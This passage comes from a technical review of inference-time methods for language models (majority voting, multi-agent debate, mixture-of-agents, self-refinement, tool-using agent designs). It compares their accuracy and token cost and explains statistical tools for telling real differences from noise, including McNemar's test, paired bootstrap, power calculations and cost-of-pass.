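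The intervals for voting, debate and mixture-of-agents overlap. All the methods answered the same questions, so the interval for a difference between two of them should be narrower, but the paper doesn't report one. Mixture-of-agents answered 27 more questions correctly than voting.

Some of that lead probably comes from choosing the best of many results. The paper's plot shows 15 configurations of mixture-of-agents and 12 of debate, but only three of voting (with 5, 10 and 20 answers). With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.45 points. If all configurations of a method were equally good and their errors were independent, the method's best score would be too high by an average of 2.5 points for mixture-of-agents, 2.4 for debate and 1.2 for voting. Selection alone would then produce 1.3 points of mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead over voting, and 1.1 points of debate's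 1.3-point lead.

The real effect is probably smaller, because an easy set of questions raises every configuration's score together. A much smaller mixture, with three models and two layers, also scored 70.1%, and the best mixtures tended to have one more model than layers. On a second benchmark and with an 8B model, two of the three mixtures that followed this rule were again on the cost-accuracy frontier. This consistency is fair evidence for mixture-of-agents, but debate's lead could easily be due to chance. Rerunning the winning configurations on new questions would settle much of this.

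The cost unit favours methods with long prompts. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated time from the number of operations and the time needed to move the model's weights through memory. With their formulas and hardware, an output token takes about 12.5 times as long as an input token, whereas several of the price lists quoted earlier charge about six times as much. Take a 200-token question and 400-token answers. The winning mixture makes 16 calls and costs as much as

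- 20 single chains in estimated time
- 24 single chains in money, at a price ratio of six
- 53 single chains in total tokens.

The choice of unit matters less than it seems for the main result, because voting did no better with 20 answers than with 10, so a larger budget would hardly have helped it. The unit matters more at low budgets, where voting is still improving. Even by their own measure, Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting for budgets of up to about three single chains.

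### Why debate may add little to a vote

In the 2024 budget comparison, agents gave less varied answers as they debated. In Mirzaei's experiment, all three agents agreed on 48–91% of questions after two rounds. This convergence can eliminate correct answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, debate lowered the share of questions that at least one agent got right from 75.0% to 73.0%, while the share stayed at 75.0% when agents revised their answers alone.

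Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a mathematical argument. They treat each agent as having a weight for every possible answer. The weights add up to A, and the agent gives the correct answer with probability p, which is that answer's share of the total. In each round the agent reads n answers, its own included, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it appears. If all agents start out the same, n·p of those answers will be correct on average, so

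expected new p = (p·A + n·p) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Individual debates may move towards or away from the right answer, but the average stays the same.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a single wrong one, so each answers correctly with probability p = 0.6. If all five first answers are right, one round of debate raises p to 0.8, and if all five are wrong, it lowers p to 0.3. Averaged over all possible first answers, p is still 0.6. A majority vote is right 68.3% of the time before the debate but only 66.7% of the time after one round, because chance errors in the first answers have influenced every agent.

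The argument assumes that agents only count answers. But debate is supposed to encourage them to read solutions and find the mistakes, so experiments are needed to show how closely real agents fit this assumption.

Experiments disagree on whether debate makes agents more accurate. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of five agents stayed nearly flat from round to round. Ferreira and colleagues found a net improvement, with debate correcting an agent's answer in 7.6% of cases and making a correct answer wrong in 4.0%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Still, voting over nine independent answers did about as well as three agents debating for three rounds, averaging 84.8% against 84.4% over four tasks. The two methods generated similar numbers of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many counting input tokens. For the same total, the vote could have included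 about 30 answers.

Choi and colleagues also compared the accuracy of voting and debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% over seven benchmarks and the best version of debate averaged 73.8%, even though debate made at least three times as many calls. Voting used only the five agents' first answers. The whole difference comes from one simple arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and the same version of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama-3.1-8B, voting scored higher even without the arithmetic test.

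They then changed the rules so that debate would no longer be neutral on average. When agents kept any answer that matched the majority, the average for two-round debate rose from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below plain voting. Preventing agents from changing correct answers raised the average far more, but that requires the answer key.

Making the agents more varied hasn't solved the problem either. Ferreira and colleagues gave agents different personalities in their prompts, and accuracy fell. They also formed 80 teams of three different models, which scored 1.0 points lower in debate than in a vote with the same models and the same number of answers (95% interval 0.5 to 1.6). With four models per team, there was no clear difference. A master's thesis by Owolabi (2026), *A Comparative Study of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language Models*, is a partial exception. At fixed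 computing budgets, debate between different models was the most accurate method for counting objects, but selection with a trained verifier was best on arithmetic.

### What combining answers could add

A majority vote uses only the agents' final answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that, under a simple model of how agents err, no other way of combining final answers does better on average when the agents are equally accurate. To do better than a vote, a method built from copies of one model therefore has to use something besides the answers, and the obvious candidate is the reasoning. A model that reads five solutions might combine a correct first step from one with a correct calculation from another and reach an answer that none of the five gave.

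Mixture-of-agents is meant to work this way, but the study by Wunderlich and colleagues provides only indirect evidence that it does. They replaced the final writer, a 70B model, with an 8B model, and accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 69.6%. When they kept the 70B final writer and made all the earlier models small, accuracy fell to 52.9%, barely above the 51.2% of an all-small mixture. A strong final writer therefore could not make up for weak drafts. If combining helps, most of the benefit probably arises in the middle layers, where strong models rewrite one another's solutions.

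Debate and mixture-of-agents both let agents read one another's reasoning, so it is not obvious why mixture-of-agents should do better. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that debate does worse because each agent's prompt keeps growing, while a mixture passes on only the latest answers. The mixture's prompt also includes a warning that some responses may be biased or incorrect and an instruction to evaluate them critically, whereas the debate prompt presents the other solutions as additional advice. The team did not test debate with the more critical prompt, so the wording could explain part of the difference. In the workflow-planning study described earlier, a control of that kind removed a tree search's whole advantage in finding correct plans.

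### Why the studies disagree about debate

| Study | Models | Tasks | What was equal | Debate compared with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzaei | 1.5B and 3B | maths | generated tokens | 2.3 to 5.6 points behind |
| Choi and colleagues | 7B and 8B | seven benchmarks | agents (debate made more calls) | 2.5 to 3.1 points behind |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 models, 0.6B to 109B | maths and multiple choice | answers generated | 0.4 points behind |
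| Wunderlich and colleagues | 70B | MMLU-Pro | estimated time | 1.3 points ahead |

The differences are smaller than the conclusions suggest. Mirzaei's intervals for the 3B model include an advantage of 1.3 points, and Ferreira and colleagues found practically no difference. The main exception is that debate did clearly worse on maths with the smallest model.

Model size may be part of the explanation, because a stronger model should be better at telling a good argument from a bad one. The evidence for this is limited. Choi and colleagues also tested a 32B model on two benchmarks, and voting and the best debate method scored within half a point of each other on both.

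Another possible reason is how much room each agent has to think. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, gave every agent a fixed window that had to hold both what it read and what it wrote. If the window has W tokens, the question takes q, each of the other n − 1 agents' messages takes m, and fixed instructions take c, an agent has

W − q − c − (n − 1) · m

tokens left for reasoning. A voting agent reads no messages, so it keeps the whole W − q − c. In 980 combinations of window, group size, model and task, voting matched or beat debate 93% of the time. Many of those results were close. Voting was significantly better in 57% of cases, debate in 0.5%, and the rest were indistinguishable. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the gap was less than one point once the window reached 6,000 tokens.

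In Wunderlich and colleagues' study, the amount agents read did not reduce how much they could write, so they could reason at full length. This would explain why voting was not much better than the other methods, but it does not explain why debate and mixture-of-agents did better than voting.

Mirzaei fixed one configuration per method in advance, which may understate what debate can do after tuning. Wunderlich and colleagues reported the best of many configurations, which probably overstates it. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave debate and voting the same maximum budget with open models. Debate was only slightly ahead on average, and many of its wins over voting were offset by losses. Most of this evidence is consistent with a true difference of a point or two in either direction.

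### Frontier models and open-ended work

None of these studies compared debate and voting at equal token budgets on one of the strongest current models. The closest is *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts, debate beat a single run by 3 to 5 points at every thinking budget from 500 to 10,000 tokens. This is an exception to the paper's general result that single agents do better.

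These results call for caution because the baseline was one run, so nobody knows whether a vote would have gained as much, and because the budgets were upper limits that a single run often left unused. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent used about 220 to 290 and a sequence of agents about 480 to 570. Prompting the single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent to think for longer shrank debate's lead to between −0.1 and 3.0 points.

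Self-criticism may become more useful as models improve. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) tested methods for translating ordinary mathematics into a language that a proof checker can read. Independent attempts worked better for two small specialised models, while repeated self-refinement worked better for GPT-5.4. The budgets were not strictly equal, so the result is not yet reliable, but it is a reason to test strong models with equal budgets.

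There is even less evidence on open-ended work. Ferreira and colleagues had models write biographies of 40 computer scientists and asked a panel of model judges which claims a reference article supported or contradicted. Of the checkable claims, 54.6% were correct in a single biography, 55.6% after debate and 64.6% in nine independent biographies pooled. Each of the nine is itself a single biography, so the ten-point gain must come from the pooling. A user who wants one finished text would need some way to merge the nine, which would use more tokens.

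Choi and colleagues tested debate on summaries of news articles, and quality barely changed over three rounds. Their figures rely on oracle selection, because they scored the agent that did best against the reference summaries in each round. The original Self-Refine study remains the best evidence that self-criticism helps with writing, but the methods it compared used different numbers of tokens.

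A fair test would compare revision with the best-of-N baseline for writing described earlier. The method in *ModeX* (2026), which chooses among drafts without a separate judge, could serve as a second baseline.

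## Checking that the difference is larger than the noise

In several of the studies above, debate and voting differed by only one or two percentage points. On 150 questions, a two-point gap is three answers, and a gap that small can easily come from the choice of questions or from lucky sampling.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A method's score then estimates its accuracy on the larger set, and the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in that estimate. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

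### Comparing question by question

Both methods should answer the same questions. An easy set then raises both scores and a hard set lowers both, so much of the luck in drawing the questions cancels out of the difference. Suppose debate and voting, at equal token cost, answer the same 200 questions:

| | Voting right | Voting wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate right | 130 | 22 |
| Debate wrong | 12 | 36 |

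Debate gets 152 questions right (76%) and voting gets 142 (71%), a difference of 5 percentage points. Only the 34 questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence about which is better.

McNemar's test uses only those 34. If the methods were equally accurate, each disagreement would favour either one with equal probability, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12, in either direction, is

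p = 2 · Σ C(34, k) / 2³⁴, summed over k from 22 to 34, which is 0.12.

Researchers usually call a difference significant when this p-value is below 0.05, so this 5-point difference is not significant. The same two accuracies could also come from a split of 14 to 4, which would give a p-value of 0.03. The test therefore can't be run from the two accuracies alone, so a paper should publish its results for each question.

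The paired bootstrap gives an interval instead of a p-value:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the difference in accuracy on the drawn questions, using both methods' results for each.
3. Repeat 10,000 times, sort the differences, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

For this table, the interval runs from about −0.5 to +10.5 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would widen it to between −3.6 and +13.6.

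The bootstrap is usually the better choice for a comparison at equal token cost. McNemar's test needs each method's answer to be marked right or wrong, but a voting baseline calculated from a stored pool gives each question a fraction, the share of random draws in which the vote was right. McNemar's test works well for comparing two sets of finished answers. In the workflow-planning study, Zhitong Chen and colleagues used it to compare their prompt-matched control with other methods. The control found correct plans significantly more often than plain sampling (p = 0.0015), but its lead over tree search was not significant (p = 1.0).

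Both methods assume that the questions are independent. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate each question into many languages, so only the groups of related questions are independent. In Miller's data, accounting for this nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, a set of translated maths problems, and tripled it on DROP, a reading test. A bootstrap can account for it by resampling whole groups instead of single questions.

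The 1.96 rule relies on a normal approximation that is unreliable on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on it are inadequate with fewer than a few hundred questions. The exact version of McNemar's test used here does not depend on the approximation.

### How many questions a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. For a true difference δ between two methods that disagree on a share d of the questions, a test at the 5% level has 80% power with about

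n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²) / δ²

questions. If the methods disagree on 15% of questions and differ by 3 points, n = 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,300. Miller gets 969 for the same difference in an example with slightly less variation.

| Questions | Smallest difference detected with 80% power, at 15% disagreement |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10.4 points |
| 200 | 7.5 points |
| 500 | 4.8 points |
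| 1,300 | 3.0 points |
| 11,800 | 1.0 point |

Most of the comparisons described so far used between 100 and 500 questions, too few to detect most of the differences they reported. GSM8K's full test set of 1,319 questions would be just large enough to detect a difference of 3 percentage points.

The 15% disagreement rate is realistic. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference on one question is roughly p · (1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy the variance is 0.16, which is equivalent to two models disagreeing on about 16% of questions. Two methods that use the same model may disagree less often, and a pilot can measure the rate.

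The smallest detectable difference also depends on how "detectable" is defined. Mirzaei states that 150 questions are enough to identify differences of about five to six points. That is roughly where an observed difference becomes significant, but a true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time. With his median standard error of 2.6 points, a true difference would have to be about 7.3 points to reach significance 80% of the time.

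### Variation between questions and between runs

Repeating a run on the same questions usually gives a different score. Miller's formula separates this variation from the variation between questions:

SE² = (V + R₁/K₁ + R₂/K₂) / n

V measures how much the methods' true difference varies from question to question. R₁ and R₂ measure how much each method's result on a single question varies between runs, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of runs. Adding questions reduces the whole expression, while adding runs reduces only the last two terms.

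Extra runs are often worthwhile because most of the noise tends to come from variation between repeated answers to the same question. On MATH-500, Sida Wang found that the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from repeated answers. If it is exactly half, four runs of each method cut the total standard error by 37%, and no number of runs can cut it by more than 55%. On HumanEval's 164 problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to be significant without pairing, by 8 points with pairing, and by only 2 to 4 points when the paired results are also averaged over many runs.

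With several runs per question, the analyst should average each question's results before comparing the methods. Counting every answer as a separate question would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

The spread of results across questions in a single run reflects both variation between questions and run-to-run variation, provided that the randomness is independent from one question to the next. Mirzaei ran each method once and warns that his intervals therefore leave out run-to-run variation, which overstates the problem. They leave out only variation that affects a whole run at once, such as a server fault or an unannounced change to a hosted model. Intervals based on the spread of total scores over repeated runs are much worse, because they leave out the variation between questions entirely.

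*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured run-to-run variation for coding agents by running 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the software can still change a token. In one case, two runs wrote the same 93 tokens and then differed in a minor word choice. One then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

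A lower temperature can also change what the experiment measures. With the same agent program, one of the models solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because it can turn variation between runs, which averaging the runs would remove, into variation between questions, which would remain.

| Kind of method | Runs per question |
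|---|---|
| One greedy chain on the experimenter's own hardware | 1, if a second run on a few questions gives identical text |
| Voting from a stored pool | No extra runs if the pool is several times larger than the vote |
| Debate, best-of-N and other sampled methods | About 4, or more if a pilot shows large variation |
| Agents that use tools | 2 to detect a 5-point difference, 9 for 2 points, 36 for 1 point |

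The figures for agents come from Bjarnason and colleagues, who assumed a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. These figures apply to a fixed set of 500 tasks. Thirty-six runs can show that one agent is a point better on those tasks, but the other agent might still score higher on a different 500.

### Putting an interval on the cost

Token costs need intervals as well, because a few very expensive questions often dominate the average. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. The median session cost $0.61 at list prices, but the mean was $9.70 because 1% of sessions cost $178 or more. In a sample of 100 sessions, one $178 session would add $1.78 to the mean.

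The mean determines the bill, so a thousand such sessions cost about $9,700, not $610. The cost multiplier therefore uses means, but the medians are worth reporting too because they show what a typical question costs. Averaging each question's cost ratio can give a badly wrong answer. If a method costs 10 cents on each of two questions, and the baseline costs 1 cent on the first and 19 cents on the second, the total bills are equal but the average ratio is 5.3.

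Repeated runs are also needed to measure token use, which can vary widely between runs on the same problem. In the study described earlier, reasoning tokens on one maths problem varied up to 9.7-fold. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports differences of up to 30-fold between coding runs on the same task, with the most expensive of four runs costing about twice as much as the cheapest on average.

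The same bootstrap gives an interval for the multiplier. In each resample, the analyst divides the method's mean cost by the baseline's mean cost on the same questions. If each method's costs have a standard deviation equal to their mean, and the two methods' costs have a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier's standard error is roughly 1/√n of its value, where n is the number of questions. With 100 questions, a multiplier of 5 would have an interval of about 4 to 6. The interval is probably too narrow when the cost distribution has a very long tail, because resampling cannot include expensive questions that the original sample missed.

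For each resample of questions, the program should recalculate both the method's accuracy and its mean token count, because hard questions tend to use more tokens and have more wrong answers. It should then rebuild the voting curve from the same questions, read voting's accuracy at the new token count, and take the difference between the two accuracies. The final interval then includes the uncertainty about which point on the curve to compare against. This matters most for methods that use few tokens, where the curve is steeper. With Mirzaei's smallest model on GSM8K, voting gained about 0.7 points per 100 tokens between 300 and 1,200 tokens, but less than 0.1 points per 100 at around 2,500.

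### Testing many methods and choosing the best

If seven methods are all exactly as good as voting, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking significantly different, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁷ = 30%. With 36 comparisons it is 84%.

The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when the tests are not independent. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If four methods have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two are significant and the third is not, although it would have passed the 0.05 threshold as a single test.

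In Mirzaei's experiment, 15 differences had intervals that excluded zero. Five of these, including a 5.7-point advantage for a single greedy chain over voting, were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons within each model and benchmark. Researchers should decide which comparisons the correction will cover before they see the results.

Reporting the best of many configurations also inflates a score, as it probably did for mixture-of-agents in the last section. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this bias for the 173 entries on a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The top two entries tied at 79.2%, which was about 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

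Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the same effect in prompt tuning, with 11 open models on maths and law questions. Scoring the best prompt on the same questions used to pick it gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. In 67 of 176 cases, it also led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

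Much of that gap, however, reflects real differences between prompts rather than luck. The reference is a nearly equally weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, so the best prompt should score above it. A fairer estimate comes from another of their procedures, which repeatedly chose a prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other. The resulting scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when the same questions were used for both steps. A difference of that size is still enough to account for many published gains.

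The remedy is to choose prompts, numbers of agents and stopping thresholds on development questions, then run the final configuration on test questions that were not used to choose it. Zhitong Chen and colleagues set aside 50 of their 233 tasks for development. Five of the other 183 had still influenced some settings, so they repeated the analysis without those five and reached similar conclusions. If there are too few questions to set any aside, a reasonable substitute is to split them in half at random many times, each time choosing the settings on one half and scoring them on the other.

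### When the test finds no difference

When a result is not significant, the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. In the 200-question example, the interval includes both zero and a 10-point gain for debate, so calling the two methods equal would be a mistake.

Showing that two methods are practically equal requires a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The usual rule is to accept them as equal if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the rule combines two one-sided tests at 5% each. To show only that a cheaper method is good enough, it is sufficient to check the lower end of the interval.

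The researcher should write down the margin before running the test, based on how much lost accuracy the decision can tolerate. If the cheaper method saves 2 cents per question and a correct answer is worth $1, a loss of up to 2 percentage points is acceptable. After seeing an interval of −3 to +1, it is tempting to decide that a 3-point loss doesn't matter.

Small margins are expensive to test. If two methods are in fact equally accurate and disagree on 15% of questions, showing that they are within 2 points of each other with 80% power takes about

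(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.15 / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 questions.

None of the debate studies in the last section came close to that for a single model and benchmark. Mirzaei compared judging with counting on 150 questions, using the 7-billion-parameter model. The 95% intervals for judging's advantage over counting were −5.3 to +0.7 points on GSM8K and −4.7 to +2.0 on MATH-500, so judging could be slightly better or several points worse.

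## Reaching a verdict and reporting it

An evaluator who has measured accuracy, cost and the uncertainty in both still has to choose a method. Papers combine accuracy and cost into several summary measures, which can rank the same methods in opposite orders. The table applies the common measures to the opening case, in which Mirzaei's smallest model answered 150 grade-school maths questions.

| Measure | One chain of thought | Debate | Voting at debate's cost |
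|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 74.0% | 79.2% |
| Tokens per question | 292 | 2,539 | 2,539 |
| Accuracy per 1,000 tokens | 247 points | 29 points | 31 points |
| Tokens per correct answer | 406 | 3,431 | 3,206 |
| Extra tokens per extra correct answer, compared with one chain | | 112,000 | 31,000 |
| Tokens needed to reach 74.0% | cannot reach it | 2,539 | about 850 |
| On the cost-accuracy frontier | yes | no | yes |

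Accuracy per token is accuracy divided by cost. Tokens per correct answer is cost divided by accuracy, so the two always give the same ranking. The extra cost per extra correct answer compares two methods with costs c₁ and c₂ and accuracies A₁ and A₂:

(c₂ − c₁) / (A₂ − A₁)

The equal-token comparison measures accuracy at a fixed number of tokens, and debate scored 74.0% against 79.2% for voting. The result can also be reported as the number of tokens each method needs to reach a fixed accuracy. Voting would reach 74.0% with about a third of debate's tokens. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, points out in a research note that this second measure is finite only if a method can reach the target at all. Sixteen votes scored 80.9% here, so voting may never reach 85%, however many votes are used.

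The frontier leaves out every dominated method, meaning one that another method matches or beats on both accuracy and cost. Choosing between two methods is easy when one dominates the other. In *ParetoSaddler*, for example, Qian, Park and colleagues (2026) automatically rewrote the prompts, tools and control logic around an agent. On one benchmark, the agent's score rose from 70.9% to 81.4% while its cost fell from $1.17 to $1.01 per task. Frontiers also tend to be short. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues found that, on average, less than a third of the tested models were on a benchmark's frontier. But the frontier cannot show which of the remaining methods to choose.

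### Why simple ratios favour weak methods

A method that uses m times as many tokens as a baseline needs fewer tokens per correct answer only if its accuracy is more than m times as high. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so this is impossible against a baseline with accuracy A once m reaches 1/A. For the single chain above, that limit is 1 / 0.72 = 1.39. Debate used 8.7 times as many tokens as the single chain, so it would have needed more tokens per correct answer even if it had answered every question correctly.

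*Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (Si, Lee and Bastani, 2026) reports accuracy per unit of computation for several ways of dividing work between a small model and a larger one. The small model alone has the best ratio on all three of the paper's maths benchmarks. On GSM8K it scores 85.2% for about 1 trillion operations, while the paper's own method scores 94.5% for 2 trillion. Most users would double the computation to remove more than half of the errors. Si and colleagues caution that, for API costs, the ratio may be meaningful only for comparing methods of similar accuracy.

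In the extreme case, cost per correct answer favors a model that guesses. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to pick options at random on GPQA-Diamond's four-option science questions, and each correct answer cost about $0.0002. OpenAI's o1 got 73.8% right at $0.25 per question, or $0.34 per correct answer, which is over a thousand times more. Erol and colleagues recommend excluding models that guess, or charging for failed attempts.

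Dividing by accuracy also fixes the value of a correct answer in advance. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* uses the ratio but leaves readers to judge whether that value suits their application. It suits someone with an endless supply of interchangeable problems and a free, reliable way to check answers, such as a team collecting verified proofs. That person wants the most correct answers per dollar and loses nothing by skipping a problem.

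### What cost-of-pass shows about voting

Erol and colleagues define a model's cost-of-pass on a problem as C/R, where C is the expected cost of an attempt and R is the probability that it is correct. If attempts are independent, a success takes 1/R attempts on average, so C/R is the expected cost of trying until one succeeds. A user's expected cost is C/R only if they can check each attempt for free and stop at the first correct one.

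The cost-of-pass for a set of problems depends on whether cost is divided by accuracy before or after averaging. Suppose an attempt costs 1 cent, half the problems have R = 0.9, and half have R = 0.1. Average cost divided by average accuracy is 2 cents, but the average of the per-problem costs-of-pass is 5.6 cents, because each hard problem has a cost-of-pass of 10 cents. Erol and colleagues average the per-problem values, so a single problem that a model never solves would make the average infinite. To keep it finite, they use the cheapest option for each problem among the available models and a human expert, who costs about $58 per question on GPQA-Diamond.

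They then measured how much inference-time methods lowered this average for six models without reasoning training. Voting over three or four answers did not lower it on any of the six datasets. Self-refinement lowered it by 24.9% on GPQA-Diamond and 6.7% on a set of questions about social bias, but did not lower it on the other four.

Voting scores 0% because of how the score is defined. A vote over k answers costs k times as much as one answer, and it can be right only if at least one of the k is right. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − R)^k, which is never more than k · R, so the cost rises by at least as large a factor as the chance of success. Even a perfect selector would score 0%, so the result is no evidence on whether voting's additional correct answers are worth their cost.

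The 24.9% gain for self-refinement is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model call on GPQA-Diamond costs about a cent or less, so nearly all the average cost comes from questions that no model solved and so need the $58 expert. Another method in the test, which has the model set its own token budget, gained 50% on the same dataset. If four questions had been unsolved, solving one would give a gain of a quarter and solving two a gain of a half. Self-refinement's gain may therefore come from a single question out of the 128 or fewer in the sample. The calculation also kept the original answers available, so refinement simply added more attempts at each unsolved question.

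### Five agent designs on one model

In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) compared five designs that all use Gemini 2.5 Flash, counting both input and output tokens. Each is a variation on ReAct, in which the model repeatedly writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result, here for up to seven steps.

The baseline is a single run. The revision design adds one call in which the model rereads the finished run and may rewrite the answer, without using tools again. Two other designs make three runs each, then one takes a vote and the other has the model write a combined answer (synthesis). Reflexion makes up to seven runs with notes on earlier failures, and in this experiment it stopped as soon as its answer was correct.

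Simhadri ran each design three times on 500 HotpotQA questions, which require searching Wikipedia, and on 1,015 GSM8K questions, where the only tool is a calculator. The last column for each benchmark gives the extra tokens per extra correct answer, compared with the single run.

| Design | HotpotQA accuracy | Tokens per question | Extra per extra correct | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens per question | Extra per extra correct |
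|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 38.3% | 9,162 | | 75.7% | 3,720 | |
| Revision | 39.2% | 12,399 | 360,000 | 85.9% | 4,752 | 10,000 |
| Vote over three runs | 44.4% | 27,846 | 306,000 | 79.2% | 11,434 | 220,000 |
| Synthesis of three runs | 42.8% | 35,398 | 583,000 | 87.7% | 13,945 | 85,000 |
| Reflexion, stopped by the answer key | 46.0% | 46,567 | 486,000 | 84.7% | 5,676 | 22,000 |

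On HotpotQA, voting adds 6.1 points at 3.0 times the tokens, so each additional correct answer takes 18,684 / 0.061 ≈ 306,000 tokens. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that is 31 cents. The estimate is rough because voting's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.8 points over the three repeats. If the true gain were 3 points, each additional correct answer would cost 62 cents.

Reflexion adds 7.7 points at 5.1 times the tokens, but it stops once it reaches the correct answer, which Simhadri acknowledges makes the gain look larger and the token use look smaller. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark also in the study, Reflexion gained 16.2 points, but FEVER has only three possible labels, so seven blind guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. A fair comparison on HotpotQA would give Reflexion a stopping rule that a user could apply and compare it with a vote over about five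 runs. Simhadri tested a vote over only three.

Each method on the frontier should be compared with the one just below it in token use. On GSM8K, one revision pass beats voting by 6.7 points with under half the tokens, and synthesis is 1.8 points more accurate than revision. Measured against a single run, synthesis uses a moderate-looking 85,000 extra tokens per extra correct answer. For someone who could use revision instead, those 1.8 points take 9,193 more tokens per question, or about 511,000 per extra correct answer.

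Simhadri suggests that repeated runs help more in maths because separate attempts at a calculation vary, whereas repeated searches tend to find the same evidence. The synthesis results fit this explanation. But voting, which is a purer test of repetition, gained more on HotpotQA (6.1 points) than on GSM8K (3.5).

### Is the GSM8K baseline too low?

The single run's score of 75.7% is surprisingly low. In tests by Erol and colleagues, eight of ten models from 2024 and early 2025 scored above 90% on GSM8K with one call. Llama-3.1-8B, which is probably far smaller than Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 75.8%.

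Formatting faults could explain part of the gap. In one logged repeat, the single run had 0.16 failed calls per question on GSM8K, compared with 0.01 on HotpotQA. Each call had a limit of 512 output tokens, with hidden reasoning switched off. An earlier version of the experiment had a faulty stop sequence (the text at which generation ends), and the designs' scores moved closer together after Simhadri corrected it.

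The gains also fit this explanation. Voting and synthesis both start from three runs, but voting gained 3.5 points and synthesis gained 12.0. Revision gained 10.2 points from one run. Synthesis and revision both end with a call in which the model can write a new answer outside the ReAct format, and voting has no such call. Much of their advantage over voting may come from repairing answers that the ReAct format had damaged, or from solving the problem again without that format.

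Simhadri read a sample of the failed runs and found mostly wrong calculations, so formatting is probably not the whole explanation. Counting the unreadable answers and running a plain chain of thought with the same model would be easy and would help settle the question. If the plain chain scored above 90%, it would beat all five designs, probably with far fewer tokens.

### Mixing two methods

A user can send a random share q of the questions to one method and the rest to another. The average cost and accuracy of the mixture are then

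c = (1 − q) · c₁ + q · c₂

A = (1 − q) · A₁ + q · A₂,

which is a point on the straight line between the two methods. The equal-cost baseline used the same idea to fill the gaps between numbers of votes. It also gives a test for methods on the frontier, since a method below such a line is worse than choosing at random between two others.

For example, Si and colleagues compare ways of routing the steps of a solution between a local 7-billion-parameter model, which they count as free, and GPT-4.1-mini, which is billed per token. These are the results on OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems. The small model's score comes from their experiment on open models. RSD and STEER are earlier routing methods.

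| Option | Accuracy | Cost per problem | Random mixture at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 28.2% | 0 | |
| STEER | 30.0% | 0.082 cents | 31.8% |
| Si and colleagues' router | 38.6% | 0.285 cents | 40.8% |
| RSD | 40.2% | 0.293 cents | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 43.0% | 0.336 cents | |

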